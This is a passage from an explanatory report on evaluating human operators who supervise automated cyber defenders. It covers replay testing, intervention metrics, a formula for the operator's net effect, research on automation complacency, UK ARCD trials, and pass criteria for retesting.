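Later interventions complicate the comparison. An operator who steps in at 3:10 may step in again at 3:15, in response to a situation the first intervention created. The simplest solution is to let the automated defender finish alone in both versions. This isolates the effect of the first intervention but doesn't test whether the operator can follow it up.

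No public study of autonomous cyber defence appears to have tested interventions in this way, so the best model comes from robotics. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) recruited 27 people from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Each run was a recording with a designed failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage, so everyone saw the same events. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. The session then ended, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to compare how much ground the robot covered with how much an unaided robot covered.

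The 11 novices intervened earlier than the other participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. After a novice intervened, the area the robot covered didn't differ clearly from the area it covered alone (p = 0.13). The robot did better with help from the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices were about as confident as experienced participants, averaging 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while intermediate participants averaged 4.2. Confidence would therefore be a poor way to choose who supervises.

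In one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it went back down a long tunnel instead of exploring a short new one. Few participants recognised and corrected this mistake, and anyone who had already used their single intervention could not correct it.

The results are less certain than the method. Jiang and colleagues analysed each person's four runs as if they were independent. Their overall comparison of the three groups and the unaided robot gave p = 0.036, which is hard to reconcile with the p-values below 0.001 that they report for some pairs. The benefit of patience also may not carry over to cyber defence. They set the reference point for intervening at ten seconds after the robot got stuck. A stuck robot usually does little harm while it waits, but ransomware keeps encrypting files.

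### When replay fails

Replaying a session requires a program that chooses the attacker's moves from the current state of the network and responds the same way each time the same situation arises. A recording of the attacker's commands isn't enough because the defender may act differently in the replay. For example, if the defender isolates a laptop that stayed online in the original session, the recorded commands that went through it will fail.

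If the attacker is a person, nobody can know what they would have done in the other version of the session. The same problem arises with an attacking program that learns during the session, unless the researcher can restore everything it had learned. Researchers can instead allow interventions in a random half of comparable sessions and forbid them in the rest. This measures the average effect of allowing operators to intervene, but not the effect of any particular intervention.

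In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) compared real robots working with and without a human operator over 16 search missions lasting ten hours in total. The teams with an operator found more items, covered more new ground and went longer between safety problems, but scores were similar in routine conditions. This suggests that a test made up of routine attacks could miss most of what operators contribute.

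The researchers also replayed the logs of four earlier missions to see how operators had been involved. Replayed logs help identify interventions, but they cannot show what the robots would have done if left alone.

Operators in the 16 missions intervened both to get robots out of trouble and to send them towards promising areas. Operators in a SOC may also redirect a defender that is working acceptably, for example by telling it to protect the payroll server first because it is payday. A test would penalise this if it counted every change to an acceptable action as needless. Replay can show whether the change reduced the damage.

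Even a successful replay only covers the attackers in it. Frazer-Nash reports that, in the UK's ARCD programme, BAE Systems tested the winner of one of the CAGE competitions and found that attackers who varied their strategy could easily exploit it. Against a new attacker, the defender may make different mistakes at different moments, and an intervention that used to help may do harm. The researcher should therefore use several attackers, including one trained specifically to beat this defender.

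### Measuring the interventions

Suppose the defender takes 200 actions during a test, of which 40 are wrong. The operator stops 30 of the wrong actions and replaces 25 of those 30 with the right action. The operator also makes 24 of the 160 correct actions worse.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the start of a fault to the operator's first sign of suspecting it | Median 3 minutes |
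| Time to act | From that first sign to the intervention | Median 1 minute |
| Needed interventions made | Wrong actions stopped / all wrong actions | 30/40 = 75% |
| Correct replacements | Right replacements / wrong actions stopped | 25/30 = 83% |
| Needless interventions | Correct actions changed for no benefit / all correct actions | 24/160 = 15% |
| Recovery | From the intervention until services work again and the attacker is out | Median 12 minutes |

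Time to notice is the hardest of these to record. Operators could press a key as soon as they suspect a fault, but having the key may make them more watchful. Without a key, the researcher can use the moment the operator first opens the record of the faulty action, although operators may open a record without suspecting a fault.

Faults that operators never notice should stay in the results. If an operator notices six of ten faults, after one, two, three, four, five and six minutes, the median time to notice those six is 3.5 minutes. Counting the other four as taking longer than six minutes raises the median to 5.5 minutes.

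The team in the example gets 160 − 24 + 25 = 161 actions right, or 80.5%, compared with 80% for the defender alone. Supervision therefore added one correct action. Reporting only that the operator stopped 75% of the defender's errors would make the benefit seem much larger.

Now suppose the defender makes only ten errors in 200 actions, and the operator's rates stay the same. The operator repairs about six errors and spoils about 28 of the 190 correct actions. The team scores about 84%, compared with 95% for the defender alone. The operator is no worse than before but has fewer errors to repair and more correct actions to spoil. In general, the operator changes the share of correct actions by:

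Change = eg − (1 − e)b

Here e is the defender's error rate, g is the share of errors that the operator repairs (25/40, or 0.625), and b is the share of correct actions that the operator spoils (0.15). The change is zero when e = b / (g + b), or about 19%, so this operator improves the results only if the defender's error rate is higher.

A test with 40 faults in 200 actions would therefore make the operator look slightly useful, even if the operator would do harm at work, where the defender's error rate is 5%. But planting only ten faults would measure g very imprecisely. If an operator repaired six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. If they repaired 25 out of 40, the range would narrow to roughly 47% to 76%.

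The solution is to plant enough faults to measure g well, spread them over many sessions, and then put the defender's real error rate into the formula. Some sessions should have a realistic error rate to check whether g and b stay the same when errors are rare.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. At the 5% error rate, the operator spoils about 4.6 correct actions for every error they repair. Intervening could still be worthwhile if the repaired errors would have shut down the payroll server and the spoiled actions only inconvenienced a few laptop users. The replays show how much damage each intervention prevented or caused, so the researcher can add up the damage instead of counting actions.

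What counts as damage depends on what the network is for. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes an evaluation that judged ARCD defenders on a simulated military communication network by whether the network's users could still meet four mission objectives. For a company, one objective might be to pay its staff on time. Evaluators can use the same objectives to score the defender alone and with an operator.

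### What happens to people who only watch

Operators who mostly supervise automation may become worse at intervening. Slides hosted by NASA distinguish three problems: failing to notice that something is wrong, failing to understand what is wrong, and losing the manual skill needed to take over. Their example of failing to notice is a China Airlines flight that went into a barrel roll after its crew did not monitor the engine thrust. Operators may understand a situation less well because people follow and remember it better when they choose the actions themselves.

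The main evidence for these costs is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the meta-analysis, which several of them had worked on. DOA stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that the more a machine does, the better people perform with it while it works and the worse they perform when it fails.

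The meta-analysis ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then compared those rankings with people's results. More automation went with better routine performance (an average correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and lower situational awareness (−0.29). The trade-off appeared strongest where one version helped people to assess a situation and another also helped them to choose the action. Six experiments made that comparison, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, so the correlation of −0.90 with that performance is much less reliable than its size suggests.

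In a SOC, the equivalent step is moving from software that gathers evidence about the finance laptop to software that decides to isolate it. In the meta-analysis, however, the automation failed completely and people had to do the whole task by hand. A SOC should test both whether operators notice a complete failure and whether they notice when software that is still running has isolated the wrong machine, because these are different problems.

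Researchers dispute whether the effect applies to experienced professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They then studied licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the crews' situational awareness rose with more automation and that the crews handled failures no worse.

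Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in the plant, not in the automation, which kept guiding crews through procedures while a valve failed to close. Better guidance might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, but that is little evidence of what happens when the guidance itself is faulty. They also object that the awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings were important, not their current values, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues nevertheless accept that the effect in real work remains an open question.

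A cyber defence test could easily repeat the nuclear study's problem. If researchers plant a difficult attack and the automated defender handles it correctly, they learn nothing about how operators respond when it makes a mistake. To test that, they have to build the fault into the defender's actions.

Interface design may reduce the harm done when automation fails. Slides from an event at the National Academies summarise 15 studies of automation that showed people what it was doing and why. This transparency reduced the harm from a failure in 12 of the studies and increased it in none. Explaining the automation before people use it is another form of transparency. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants beforehand what information an imperfect aid used to recommend ways to avoid ship collisions. Participants then followed the aid more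 and performed better. This doesn't show that they also became better at rejecting its mistakes.

Practice may help too. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a logistics game to compare people who had early guidance on using an AI partner with people who learned at their own pace. Teams with guided practice were more robust and tended to score higher. A later analysis of the data suggested that the timing of people's AI use mattered, particularly in the highest-stakes periods. Operators' training should include moments when the automated defender wrongly does nothing, because practice at spotting wrong actions may not teach people to look for missing ones.

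Researchers can test separately for the three problems on NASA's slides. They can plant a fault in the defender without warning the operator. If the operator misses it, the researchers can say that the defender has made a mistake and ask what it is. An operator who then finds it quickly probably wasn't watching closely, while one who still can't find it may not understand what the defender is doing. To test manual skill, researchers can switch off the defender and have operators contain an attack by hand, before they start supervising and again six months later. A second group that still handles some attacks by hand would show whether any decline comes from lack of practice.

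### Trials with military users in the UK

Frazer-Nash reports that a company called Tulpa was building a console for managing automated defenders in simulated scenarios, for use in the ARCD programme's trials of different degrees of autonomy. Users could set the defender's policies, monitor it, correct its behaviour while it ran and review its actions afterwards. Tulpa had interviewed military stakeholders more than ten times about what users needed, and planned to use their reactions to the prototypes to draw up a route to "full auto" defence. The work was still under way in the programme's final months.

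Frazer-Nash's account, published after the programme ended, doesn't give the number of participants, the design or the results. Public information therefore doesn't show whether users stopped the defender's mistakes, interfered with its correct actions or performed better in one mode than another.

Other public work on cyber defence leaves the same gap. *Adapt and Overcome* surveyed 103 people about how much autonomy an AI teammate should have in ten written incident-response scenarios, and interviewed 22 of them. The researchers concluded that the right level of autonomy could depend on how formal and predictable the team's work was at each stage. Participants only gave opinions about imagined situations and did not have to intervene in any of them.

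An experiment comparing the modes is technically possible. *Policy and Technical Recommendations*, an MIT thesis, describes three interfaces for the same autonomous cyber system, with the human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Researchers could give operators the first two with comparable attacks and planted faults, in random order, and use the fully autonomous version as the baseline. The modes should produce different mistakes. If an operator is distracted for five minutes, every action that needs approval is delayed, but when the operator is only supervising, every action goes ahead unchecked.

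### Setting pass criteria and retesting

The people responsible for the network should set the limits before the test, because almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards. The formula for the operator's effect can help them choose these limits. If the defender is wrong 5% of the time, the operator repairs 62.5% of its errors and all mistakes are equally harmful, the operator does as much harm as good by spoiling about 3.3% of correct actions. An operator who spoils 15% does far more harm than good.

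The test should also be large enough to show that the true rate is below the limit. If operators spoil two of 200 correct actions, the rate is 1%, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 3.1%, which just passes. With three spoiled actions, it is about 3.8%, which fails. (This assumes that the actions are independent. If many of them come from the same operator or the same attack, the test needs more.)

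Similar limits should apply to missed errors and to the time operators take to stop errors, with stricter limits for actions that are hard to undo. Four minutes may be quick enough to stop the faulty isolation of one laptop, but not of a hospital's patient records.

The team should have to meet the limits under the worst stress in the test, not on average. Suppose operators miss 10% of the defender's errors when calm, 15% when alerts flood in and 35% in the last hour of a long shift. The average is 20%, which would satisfy a limit of 25%, but an attacker can choose to strike in the last hour. The SOC could still approve the team for shorter shifts. The worst of several results may partly reflect bad luck, so the test plan can allow one repeat of that condition with new cases. The defender should also face the same attacks without an operator, because a stressed operator who fails to meet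 the limit might still be better than none.

Frazer-Nash was also developing a way to assess how ready ARCD's most mature defenders were for use, based on standard scales of technical maturity and the Ministry of Defence's policy for dependable AI. When people supervise the defender, such an assessment should also include the operators' results, because operators can undo the good work of even a mature defender.

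A SOC should repeat the test when the defender gets a new model, more permissions, a different interface or a different network to protect, even if the change improves the defender. In the invented example, the operator barely helped when the defender's error rate was 20%, but lowered the score by 11 points when it fell to 5%. The new version may also make unfamiliar mistakes while operators keep looking for the old ones.

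The retest needs some new cases, because operators may remember the old faults, and some cases as hard as the earlier ones, so that the results are comparable. A language model hosted by another company may change without notice, so if the defender relies on one, the SOC should also retest on fixed dates. Until the new version passes, operators can approve its actions one by one, or the SOC can keep running the old version.
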